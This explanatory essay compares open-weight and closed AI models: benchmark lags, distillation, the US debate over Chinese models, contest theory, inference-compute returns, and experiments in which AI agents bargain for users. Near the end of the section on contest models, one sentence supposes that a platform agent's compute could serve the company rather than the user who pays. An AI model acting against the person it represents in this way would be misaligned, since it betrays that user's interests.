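Developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* (2026) looks for signs of this by comparing nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions developers mostly can't see. For each benchmark, it sets several score thresholds and measures how long an open-weight model took to cross each one after a closed model first did. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

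Some of that difference may have other causes. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, which may slightly degrade the models' performance. Some private benchmarks are also partly exposed to closed developers, which would inflate the gap. Still, the analysis suggests that open models probably lag further in real work than on any benchmark, because large closed developers have more business customers to learn from. Epoch AI expects small models to be the most heavily tuned to particular tests, so home users have particular reason to doubt published scores.

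The private tests also give reason to doubt that open-weight models are catching up. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues find instead that the lag has shrunk. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. This took eight and a half months in the reasoning era and about five in the agent era. But they chose the benchmarks and the starting models themselves, and they write that developers can easily train for public tests. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their composite score, yet they prefer Fable for their daily work.

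Mozilla's comparison of Kimi K3 and Fable 5 suggests where such a preference might come from. Among the tests both models took, the gap was widest in professional knowledge work, where Fable led by 92 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Long documents are another weak point. On a test of finding several facts in a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. Writing an insurance appeal is professional work with long documents, so the policyholder may be further behind than a general index implies.

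All these estimates also leave out unreleased closed models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They guess that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5. If Anthropic had a similar head start today, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag would become 207 days, or almost seven months. Moonshot presumably has unreleased models too, but its customers can't use those either. The longer lag matters to somebody in conflict with an AI developer or with a government that gets early access, but not to somebody in conflict with an insurer, which has to wait for the release like everyone else.

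Some institutions can get models that ordinary customers cannot. According to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, but this gives an insurer's claims department no advantage. Because the underlying model is the same, Raschka's comparison with Fable 5.2 should be a good guide to general ability, but it doesn't cover what approved organisations can do in those two fields.

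### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months shows how old the open-weight model's abilities are. How much worse the model is depends on how fast closed models have improved in the meantime:

gap in points = lag in months × points gained per year / 12.

Epoch AI finds that closed models without built-in reasoning improved by 6 points a year, and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. The last row below is hypothetical and shows the effect of a further doubling.

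| Frontier's pace | Gap with a four-month lag | Gap with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 2 points | 3 points |
| 14 points a year | 4.7 points | 7 points |
| 28 points a year | 9.3 points | 14 points |

An open-weight user who stayed exactly four months behind would thus have seen the gap more than double. The writer Zvi made this point in July in *On Kimi K3*, guessing that the model was about six months behind, less than its predecessors, but adding that "the months are denser now". For the same lag, faster progress also widens the gap in task length. If closed models' time horizons doubled every 2.75 months instead of every 5.5, a 4.4-month lead would mean they could handle tasks three times as long as open models could, instead of 1.74 times.

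The gap can also shrink while the lag stays the same, as it did in summer 2026. No closed model released between June and the end of August beat Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index. On 1 September, Kimi K3 was 5 points behind it, compared with the spring average of 8. But closed models had passed Kimi K3's level in early March, so by the strict test the lag was still six months.

### Who supplies open-weight models

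The few developers that release leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Hedlin names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Without the Chinese models, the best open-weight model on Raschka's list would be Amazon's Ergo, and the lag would grow from three months to six.

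More American models are coming. In October, the startup Reflection AI released its first model, Beam, which has 501 billion parameters (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Nvidia has invested about $800 million in the company and has a commercial reason to keep open weights available, since people who run their own models need chips.

The Chinese developers' reasons are less certain to last. The House committees' report argues that Beijing wants the world to depend on Chinese AI, and that state funds and subsidised compute help the developers bear heavy losses. The committees are hostile observers and want Congress to act, so their account of Beijing's motives calls for some caution. But they also describe changes that are easier to check. New licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered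 limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. The licence terms would hardly affect a policyholder who runs a downloaded copy, but they might affect a company that hosts the model for her.

Open-weight developers also depend to some extent on the closed models they compete with. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy an Anthropic model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The House committees describe Chinese developers collecting outputs through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

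If distillation explains much of the progress, preventing it could lengthen the lag. The government began to help closed developers do this in April, when the White House promised in a memo to increase information sharing and improve detection, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). In October, Anthropic reported that new defences had cut the reasoning text that outsiders could extract from its models by 90 to 99%, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Zhou notes that Anthropic also called on other providers to do the same, because distillers could otherwise move to a less protected service.

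It is too early to tell whether this is working. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro a few weeks later, and the model was only 64 days behind, closer than Kimi K3 had been at its release. But Moonshot may have collected most of the training data before October, so models released in 2027 will be a better test.

### Washington's debate over a ban

The US government has considered restricting Chinese open-weight models at least twice. In summer 2025, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules based on its powers over supply chains, but officials who feared the rules would hurt innovation stopped them, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The idea came back in July 2026, after some of those officials had left and Chinese models had become stronger. The options were sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies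 doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites the New York Times.

Much of the AI industry objected, and the administration backed off. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter, signed by Meta, Microsoft and others, that defended open weights (Fortune, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). OpenAI's Greg Brockman also signalled opposition, although OpenAI sells closed models.

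Congress has since taken up narrower measures. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill that would promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. A bill introduced on 1 October would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's proposed defence budget law would go further for the Defense Department by also covering models others have derived from Chinese ones. According to Zhou, none of these restrictions was law as of mid-October, and there was no general ban.

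*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that a ban could not recall copies people already have, so governments can act only at certain chokepoints. Cloud computing is an obvious one, because the best open-weight models need servers. If American cloud companies could no longer host Chinese models, somebody could keep using a Qwen model on a gaming card, though it would fall further behind newer models each month. A consumer group that runs Kimi on rented American servers would have to find a foreign host or switch to an American model such as Ergo.

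## When does more compute decide a contest?

An institution can usually use more compute in a dispute than the person it is dealing with, and sometimes a newer model. Whether this advantage decides the outcome depends on the kind of dispute. Ten times the compute might win a negotiation, but it can't make a correct claim form incorrect. Much of the theory comes from military studies, where scholars have long asked how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given defence.

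### The offence-defence balance

Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined the offence-defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. In ground war, an attacker needs three times as many soldiers as the defender, according to an old rule of thumb. Many people believe cyber conflict favours the attacker instead. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for an offensive advantage in cyber conflict and nine for a defensive one. Lohn expects AI to strengthen some of these arguments and weaken others, and so gives no single answer about which side it will help.

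In a consumer dispute, either side can be the attacker. A policyholder attacks when she challenges her insurer's refusal to pay for a scan, and defends when a company tries to talk her into a bad deal or a thief tries to get into her account.

A fixed ratio implies that only relative spending matters. If $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, then $6 million must just overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) questioned this in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* by asking what happens when both sides increase their spending in proportion. In one of their examples, a wall along half a border achieves little because attackers go round it, but a wall along all of it may stop them. The defender can therefore gain from doubling its budget even if the attacker doubles its own.

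They found a more surprising pattern in a model of software flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws that nobody knows about. The attacker finds A of them, the defender finds and repairs D, and the two searches are independent. The attacker can then expect to have

S = A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws, for A and D up to N. If there are ten flaws and both sides find one, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. This rises to 2.5 if both find five, then falls to 0.9 if both find nine and to zero if both find all ten. So growth in spending favours the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion, where the defender eventually has enough troops to hold the whole front.

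Four conditions together are enough to produce this pattern:

- Full defence of any one point makes that point safe.
- A defender who spends enough can fully defend every point.
- At some lower level of spending, the attacker can find a gap.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it gets through somewhere and fails if it gets through nowhere.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. Suppose each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile, and every missile that isn't stopped hits the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors would then produce one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred would produce ten, so the ship does worse when both sides spend more.

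AI makes it easier to search for flaws, so both attackers and defenders will search more. Which of them gains first depends on where they are on the curve, which is hard to measure. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. But in their simple model, they also assume that nobody introduces new flaws during the contest. If developers add flaws faster than the defender can find them, the defender never reaches the safe end of the curve.

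### Cheaper compute and the performance ceiling

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modelled what happens as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms need less of it. They write a model's performance as

p = f(i),

where i is the money a developer spends on training compute. Progress in chips and algorithms raises f, with two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. For example, training a model to 93% accuracy on a standard image-recognition test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. The largest investors benefit from this too, so by the time individuals can afford some capability, the leaders have usually moved on to new ones.

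Inference can work the same way. Suppose a person can spend $20 on a task and an institution can spend $2,000, and that each tenfold increase in useful compute adds 10 points to the quality of the result, up to a maximum of 100. The table shows how the results in this invented case change as chips and algorithms improve.

| Improvement in efficiency | Person's score | Institution's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
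| None | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| 10 times | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 1,000 times | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| 10,000 times | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 100,000 times | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The gap stays at 20 points until the institution reaches the ceiling, and then it closes. Without a ceiling it would never close.

Some ceilings are technical. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving little room for improvement. Others are practical, meaning performance can still improve but nobody benefits. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a voice-controlled app with a fixed list of commands, which gains nothing from recognising rarer words. The policyholder's appeal has a practical ceiling if the reviewer checks only whether it cites the right clause and includes the right medical records.

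Even a tiny lead can be worth a lot in direct competition, and Pilz and colleagues give trading, entertainment and law as examples. This is bad for the policyholder if her dispute goes to court. A leader can also keep its position after losing its technical advantage, for instance because customers find switching troublesome.

The basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency improvements, and that people only use models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. The largest developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep many of their discoveries secret, so the real gap in training is wider than the basic model implies. People who rent or download a model can avoid much of that gap.

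### The contest function

Economists often use a simple formula for the probability that one side wins a contest:

P = x^r / (x^r + y^r).

Here x is what that side spends, y is what its opponent spends, and r measures how strongly spending affects the result. If r is 0, the contest is a coin toss no matter what either side spends. If r is very large, the bigger spender almost always wins.

The table gives the weaker side's chance of winning for several compute ratios. The last column uses the ratio from the earlier example in which the insurer develops one strategy and reuses it on every customer.

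| r | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 117,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 9% | 1% | 0.0009% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 24% | 9% | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 46% | 36% | 24% | 5% |

A side with a hundredth of its opponent's compute wins about 1% of the time if r is 1, 9% if r is 0.5, and 24% if r is 0.25. So knowing r is at least as important as knowing how much compute each side has.

In the contest function, r is exactly 1 when two people use the same model for the same task and each submits the best of their attempts. If one makes n attempts and the other makes m, all n + m attempts are equally likely to be the best, so the first person wins with probability n / (n + m). Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove an equivalent result in *When Agents Slow Down*, showing that making ten times as many attempts raises a rating by exactly 400 points on chess's Elo scale. This assumes that each side can tell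 which of its attempts is best. A computer can compare programs by timing them, but nobody has an equally reliable way to score drafts of an appeal.

The formula also ignores who is right. A simple way to include this is to multiply the weaker side's effort by a weight w, which is above 1 if it has the better case:

P = w × x^r / (w × x^r + y^r).

A side with a hundredth of its opponent's compute needs a w of 100 for an even chance if r is 1, but only 10 if r is 0.5 and about 3 if r is 0.25. Good facts can make up for a large compute disadvantage where extra compute has little effect, but they help much less where the outcome depends heavily on compute.

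### Many fronts at once

People often have several disputes going at once, and institutions may have thousands. The standard model for dividing resources among disputes is the Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel introduced in 1921. Two sides divide fixed budgets among n fronts without seeing each other's choices. Whoever puts more into a front wins it, and unused resources are worth nothing.

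Roberson (2006), in *The Colonel Blotto game*, solved the game for sides with unequal budgets and three or more equally valuable fronts. If the weaker side has a budget of X and the stronger side has Y, the weaker side wins on average a share of

X / (2Y)

of the fronts, as long as X/Y is at least 2/n. With half the stronger side's budget, it wins a quarter of them. With a tenth of the budget it wins 5% if there are at least 20 fronts, and with a hundredth it wins 0.5% if there are at least 200.

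To get even this much, the weaker side has to give up most fronts. With a tenth of the budget, it abandons each front with a probability of 90%, choosing at random so that the stronger side can't predict where it will fight. It concentrates its budget on the remaining fronts and wins about half of them. A consumer group with many similar claims could do something like this. A person whose fronts are a medical bill, a tenancy and a job would find it much harder.

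The weaker side does worse when there are fewer fronts. *Errata* (Roberson, 2010) gives its share of wins as 2/n − 2Y/(n²X) when X/Y is between 1/(n − 1) and 2/n, where X is the weaker side's budget, Y is the stronger side's and n is the number of fronts. A side with a tenth of its opponent's budget would win 4.4% of 15 fronts. If X/Y is below 1/n, the weaker side wins nothing, because the stronger side can put more than its opponent's whole budget into every front. A person with a hundredth of an institution's resources would therefore lose every one of 50 simultaneous contests.

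Better information doesn't always make up for a smaller budget. *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (2019) studies a game in which the weaker side knows more about how much each front is worth. If the weaker side's budget is less than about 2/n of its opponent's, where n is the number of fronts, it still can't win the game overall. The stronger side can commit enough to half of the fronts to be certain of winning them, and it picks the half it expects to be most valuable.

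All these results assume that the stronger side has nothing better to do with its money. Roberson and Kvasov (2008), in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*, let both sides keep what they don't spend. If the weaker side commits its whole budget X and the stronger side has money to spare, the stronger side spends

√(n × v × X / 2),

where v is the value of each front. The formula holds when there are enough fronts for the weaker side to be worth fighting, as in the following example.

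Suppose a consumer group spends $6,000 on 1,000 appeals, or $6 each, against refused bills of $2,000 each. With $2 million at stake, the insurer should spend about $77,000. The group then wins about 39 appeals, worth $77,000 to its members. If unspent money were worthless, an insurer with $50 million would put $50,000 into each appeal and win all 1,000. The amount in dispute, rather than the insurer's total wealth, limits its spending here. The group still does poorly because, in this game, whoever spends more on an appeal wins it, even if the other side is right.

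The weaker side can do much better if a single success is enough. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) reviews a version in which the defender must hold all n points and the attacker needs only one. The defender does as well as it would in an ordinary contest against an opponent with n times the attacker's budget. With equal budgets and ten points, the defender holds them all only 5% of the time. An attacker with a hundredth of the defender's budget succeeds 5% of the time if there are ten points and 50% of the time if there are 100. This can help the policyholder, who may need to find only one decisive error in the insurer's refusal, but it can also hurt her, because she has to protect every account and device she owns.

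### Four kinds of contest

Taken together, these models suggest four kinds of contest.

In a relative contest, mainly bargaining or persuasion, success depends on being better than the opponent. There is no ceiling on useful improvement, because any improvement by one side lowers the other's chances. The parameter r determines how much a compute advantage improves a side's chances. Cheaper compute doesn't help the weaker side if its opponent gets the same discount.

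In a threshold contest, the work only has to be good enough. A correct tax return is correct however much the tax authority spends on checking it. The access effect therefore helps the individual, and the leader's advantage disappears once everyone can get work that meets the standard.

A search contest depends on finding something hidden, such as a flaw in a program or a clause that contradicts a refusal. The side that needs to find only one such thing starts with a large advantage. As both sides use more compute, the balance may shift towards the attacker at first and then towards the defender.

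In some contests, a move takes far more resources to counter than to make. If an institution has to spend $100 to counter each dollar an individual spends, it needs a hundred times the individual's budget just to keep up. Encryption is the leading example, because users can multiply an attacker's work while adding almost none of their own. But the asymmetry can also favour institutions. A company can send an automated refusal with almost no effort, and the customer may need hours to answer it.

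| Kind of contest | Evidence that a real contest belongs here |
|---|---|
| Relative | Giving one side more compute keeps shifting the outcome, even if both already have plenty |
| Threshold | Success levels off at some budget and doesn't fall when the opponent spends more |
| Search | Success depends on how many flaws remain, how quickly new ones appear and how often both sides find the same ones |
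| Cost asymmetry | Countering a move costs many times as much as making it, and this ratio stays high or grows as both sides spend more |

A researcher would have to vary each side's compute separately to learn whether the policyholder's appeal depends on having enough compute or on having more than the insurer. Suppose similar appeals succeed 40% of the time when the policyholder spends $1 on compute, 60% at $10 and still 60% at $100. This would suggest that extra compute stops helping past some threshold. If the success rate fell back to 40% once the insurer also spent more, the outcome would depend at least partly on how much compute each side had relative to the other. A researcher could not reliably learn this from ordinary records of appeals, because people who spend more on an appeal probably differ in other ways too.

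One dispute can also contain several kinds of contest. Meeting the deadline and attaching the records is a threshold contest, and looking through the policy for a helpful clause is a search. If the case then depends on a judgement about whether the scan was medically necessary, persuasion matters and the contest becomes relative.

A threshold contest can become relative when more people meet the threshold than can win. A competent job application may get somebody an interview while most applications are poor. If every applicant has an agent that writes a competent one, the employer has to choose among them in some other way. The same could happen with complaints to a regulator that has the staff to investigate only a thousand a year. An insurance appeal is less likely to become relative, since the insurer owes the money to everyone with a valid claim.

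### What extra compute achieves in practice

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that letting models use more inference compute before they answer had produced especially large gains on complex tasks in mathematics, software engineering and science. Longer reasoning can sometimes make up for having an older or smaller model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that smaller models can beat larger ones on difficult reasoning tasks if the user allocates the compute well. But this depends on the task and on having a good way to check answers.

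Extra compute stops helping much at very different points, depending on the task and the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares six models on several benchmarks. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, all six had mostly stopped improving by 16,000 tokens, the usual budget for that test. On the very difficult problems of FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving with larger budgets. Better models may therefore make extra compute more useful on hard tasks. The policyholder's appeal is probably more like HealthBench, although a benchmark plateau can also mean that the grading doesn't detect further improvements.

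More reasoning can even make results worse. The experiments in *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) made two models keep reasoning past the point where they would have stopped. One of them, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, at first gained 3.2% for every 500 extra tokens. Beyond about 12,000 tokens, both models' results got worse. Results peaked at around 1,500 tokens on easy problems and at up to 8,000 on hard ones. These are small models by current standards, and an agent that decides when to stop may avoid the problem.

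Agents that work for much longer also make most of their progress early. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studies agents tasked with improving other models through further training. On a test of school mathematics, they made about 90% of their gains in the first half of their token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On a programming test, they gained 51.8 points in the first half and 9.8 in the second. On harder tasks, they kept refining their initial strategy and didn't find a better one, so an institution that runs an agent for days may get only a refined version of the agent's first idea.

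Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on r. They gave four coding agents fourteen open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster, with up to 100 million tokens per session. Automatic graders scored solutions during each session, so the researchers could compare an agent's best results at different token budgets. This comparison resembles a contest between two sides that rent the same model but can afford different amounts of inference.

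Their ratings convert easily into the contest function. If ten times the compute is worth s Elo points, then

r = s / 400.

At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase, so r was above 1. The gains shrank as budgets grew, and at the largest budgets all four agents gained less than 400. More compute still helped, but a given advantage made less difference. If this holds for disputes, the gap matters most to the policyholder while both budgets are small. Moving from 100,000 tokens to a million would help her more than moving from 10 million to 100 million. But these were optimisation problems with automatic scoring, and r could easily be lower for a letter to an insurer, where an agent gets no score to improve on.

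How a user divides compute matters too. On one packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues split 100 million tokens into three sessions and kept the best result. This beat a single long session by 264 Elo points, or about an 82% win rate, and ten short sessions by 355 points. A user who divides compute well can therefore make up for having somewhat less of it. But an institution that runs the same kind of task every day has more chances to learn the best split.

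In a comparison on one programming contest, the AI agents' progress flattened within their sessions of up to three days, while the ten best human contestants kept improving and overtook them. Liu and colleagues think this is because people continue to learn about a problem as they work on it. The agents used models from mid-2026, so newer ones may do better. But as long as the difference lasts, institutions with skilled staff have an advantage beyond their compute.

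Having several agents discuss a problem often helps less than giving a single model several attempts. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine studies of such multi-agent systems. In 53 of 123 comparisons where these systems had beaten a single run of one model, which uses far less compute, their advantage disappeared when the single model got several attempts. On average, they scored about four percentage points lower than a single model with repeated attempts or a similar compute budget. In one of the studies, a single run was right 67% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote among five independent answers 74.7%.

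Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that discussion can't add information if every agent has read the same material. Discussion could help if each agent had different evidence. An insurer, for example, might give one agent past decisions, another medical guidelines and a third the customer's file. However, in an experiment that divided evidence this way, the agents' debates did worse than random guessing on questions with four possible answers, which suggests that having the information isn't enough if agents can't combine it properly.

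Flattening returns limit what an institution can gain by working harder on one case, but it can still work on more cases. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) raises the possibility that one side's inference budget grows faster and that side uses the extra compute for more tasks, with the same amount on each. An insurer that gains nothing from a longer refusal letter might still gain from checking ten times as many claims for reasons to refuse. Customers would then need to file ten times as many appeals, though each would be no harder than before.

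Individuals who buy inference may also not know when more compute stops being worth the price, and a provider that charges by the token has little reason to tell them. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that providers can profit from using more compute even when it contributes little to the result. In its example, a model is right 70% of the time at a cost of $0.25, or 90% of the time at a cost of $1. The provider adds a 25% margin, and the user values each percentage point of accuracy at two cents. The user would be about 54 cents better off with the cheaper setting, but the provider makes more money from the expensive one. Under a flat monthly subscription, each extra token costs the provider money, so the subscriber is more likely to get too little compute than too much.

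### What the models leave out

The models so far ignore the advantages an insurer has before a dispute begins, such as having written the policy. Paarporn and Marden describe a variant of Colonel Blotto that allows for some of this by giving one side a head start on each front. The side with the head start wins if

x + p ≥ y,

where p is the size of the head start. If p is larger than anything the opponent can spend, compute makes no difference at all. A policy that clearly excludes the scan would be such a case, and the policyholder would need a law that overrides the exclusion.

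Most of the models also cover a single round. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that more rounds would not usually change the pattern they found, but they did not explore this in depth. In real disputes, delay can also favor the institution, because an insurer can wait a year for a decision while a patient may need the next scan in a month. But several stages of appeal give a customer more than one chance to win. If each of three stages independently offered a 24% chance, she would win about 56% of the time, provided she appealed after each loss.

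The formulas treat each side's effort as a single number, but compute is only one part of that effort and can't replace other parts, such as access to the insurer's records. A reviewer with only ten minutes for an appeal will miss most of the difference between a good letter and an excellent one, which lowers r and helps the side with less compute.

Colonel Blotto and the contest function also have a winner and a loser, but many disputes end in a settlement. Both sides may prefer a quick payment of $1,500 to a long argument over $2,000, and an agent that recognises this could save them both money. The insurer will offer less if it knows that the policyholder can't afford to continue. The unequal contest therefore influences the settlement even when it never takes place.

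Finally, the models assume that everything a side spends works in its favour. With a platform agent, some of the compute the user pays for could serve the company's interests instead.

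## What happens when a weaker agent bargains with a stronger one?

In experiments so far, agents on weaker models have usually got somewhat worse deals than agents on stronger ones. Most of these experiments use invented buyers and sellers. The main exception is *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 Anthropic employees let agents trade their real belongings in December 2025.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, the prices they had in mind and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions, and each agent got $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack, and nobody could step in. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that left a participant with a duplicate of a snowboard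 they owned.

Anthropic ran four versions of this market. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Participants exchanged real goods in only one of the all-Opus markets, so the measured losses from having a weaker agent were hypothetical. Participants didn't know which market was real when they rated their deals.

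The table compares how people did with Opus and with Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Measure | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
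| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so a Haiku user lost roughly an eighth of the average price on each deal. The average person in the real market took part in 5.4 deals, so the worse prices would cost a Haiku user about $14 in total, and missing two deals could easily matter more.

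Some individual gaps were much larger. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. The estimates in the table are a better guide than those averages, which cover different sets of items, because they compare prices for the same item across markets.

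Even these estimates may overstate how well Opus haggles. Anthropic notes that the price comparison covers only completed deals, and that Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities. That skill would still have benefited participants, but it wouldn't help the policyholder whose insurer refuses to pay for her scan, because she can't take the same bill to a more generous insurer.

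People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and Opus users rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest preference for Opus. The difference is easy to miss because someone who gets $38 for a broken bike has no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65. If customers of commercial agents can't see the difference either, they will have little reason to leave a provider whose agent bargains badly.

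Participants' instructions about bargaining style had no significant effect. Sellers who asked for an aggressive agent got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for that, the difference was about $1, which could easily be due to chance. Buyers who asked for an aggressive agent paid 56 cents more. The agents could follow instructions about style. One negotiated throughout as a cowboy down on his luck, as its user had asked. With so few participants, though, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

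### Project Swap

A more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), studied how well agents know the people they represent. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and traded the books, aiming for everyone to take home one they would enjoy.

Anthropic also asked participants to rank ten books and compared their rankings with those their agents had inferred. The agents put 61% of pairs in the right order. A typical agent got about 27 of the 45 possible pairs right, while random guessing would have got 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is a weak basis for making decisions on somebody's behalf.

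The agents traded well with what they knew, and Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to what they didn't know about their users. Better bargaining can't fix this, because an agent that wrongly thinks its user loves thrillers will still get the wrong book, even on better terms. The policyholder's agent would need to know whether she would take $1,500 today over a chance of $2,000 in six months, and whether she will need another scan soon. Her insurer can instruct its own agent more easily, since it mostly wants to pay less and can work out in advance how much a quick settlement is worth.

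Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did, but this time the instructions had some effect. According to *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, agents told to be tough and merciless did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books their users liked less so that every agent would get one. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Project Deal, because dozens of repeats can reveal an effect too small to show up in four markets.

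### Does it matter who has the better model?

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its user's budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. Each model played both roles against every model, for up to 30 rounds per negotiation.

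Stronger models generally got better prices as both buyers and sellers, and OpenAI's o3 did best overall. To isolate the effect of size, Zhu and colleagues also tested six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The larger versions won bigger discounts as buyers and conceded less as sellers, whether they faced each other or DeepSeek-R1.

The seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. When the weakest model, GPT-3.5, was the seller, the average discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, it varied by 14.9 points between sellers. Because the company is usually the seller, consumers may gain little by upgrading their own models, and every customer could pay a good deal more if the company upgrades its model.

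A newer study, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), found a similar pattern in 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The study measured success by each side's share of the surplus, the total gain from making a deal compared with not making one.

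When GPT-5.2 played both sides, the buyer got 37.9% of the surplus. Replacing the buyer with the much smaller GPT-5-mini lowered that share by only 2.7 points, to 35.2%. But when two models from one family swapped roles as buyer and seller, the split moved by roughly 17 points. If that figure holds for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, replacing the seller with GPT-5-mini instead would have raised the buyer's share by about 14 points, so the seller's model would again have mattered far more than the buyer's.

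It isn't clear why. Secret information can't fully explain it, because the seller had it in one study and the buyer had it in the other. The pattern may not be general, since Opus was worth about as much to buyers as to sellers in Project Deal. Liang and Xu also cite earlier research in which buyer agents outperformed supplier agents.

### Strong models that bargain badly

General ability doesn't reliably predict bargaining results when the models come from different companies. Liang and Xu found that Alibaba's best Qwen model kept 27% of the surplus when it sold to another company's best model, the worst result of any seller in these pairings. Google's best model kept 48% as a seller and got 67% as a buyer. When the same model played both sides, the buyer got 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. A user who pays for a more capable model could therefore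 get a worse negotiator.

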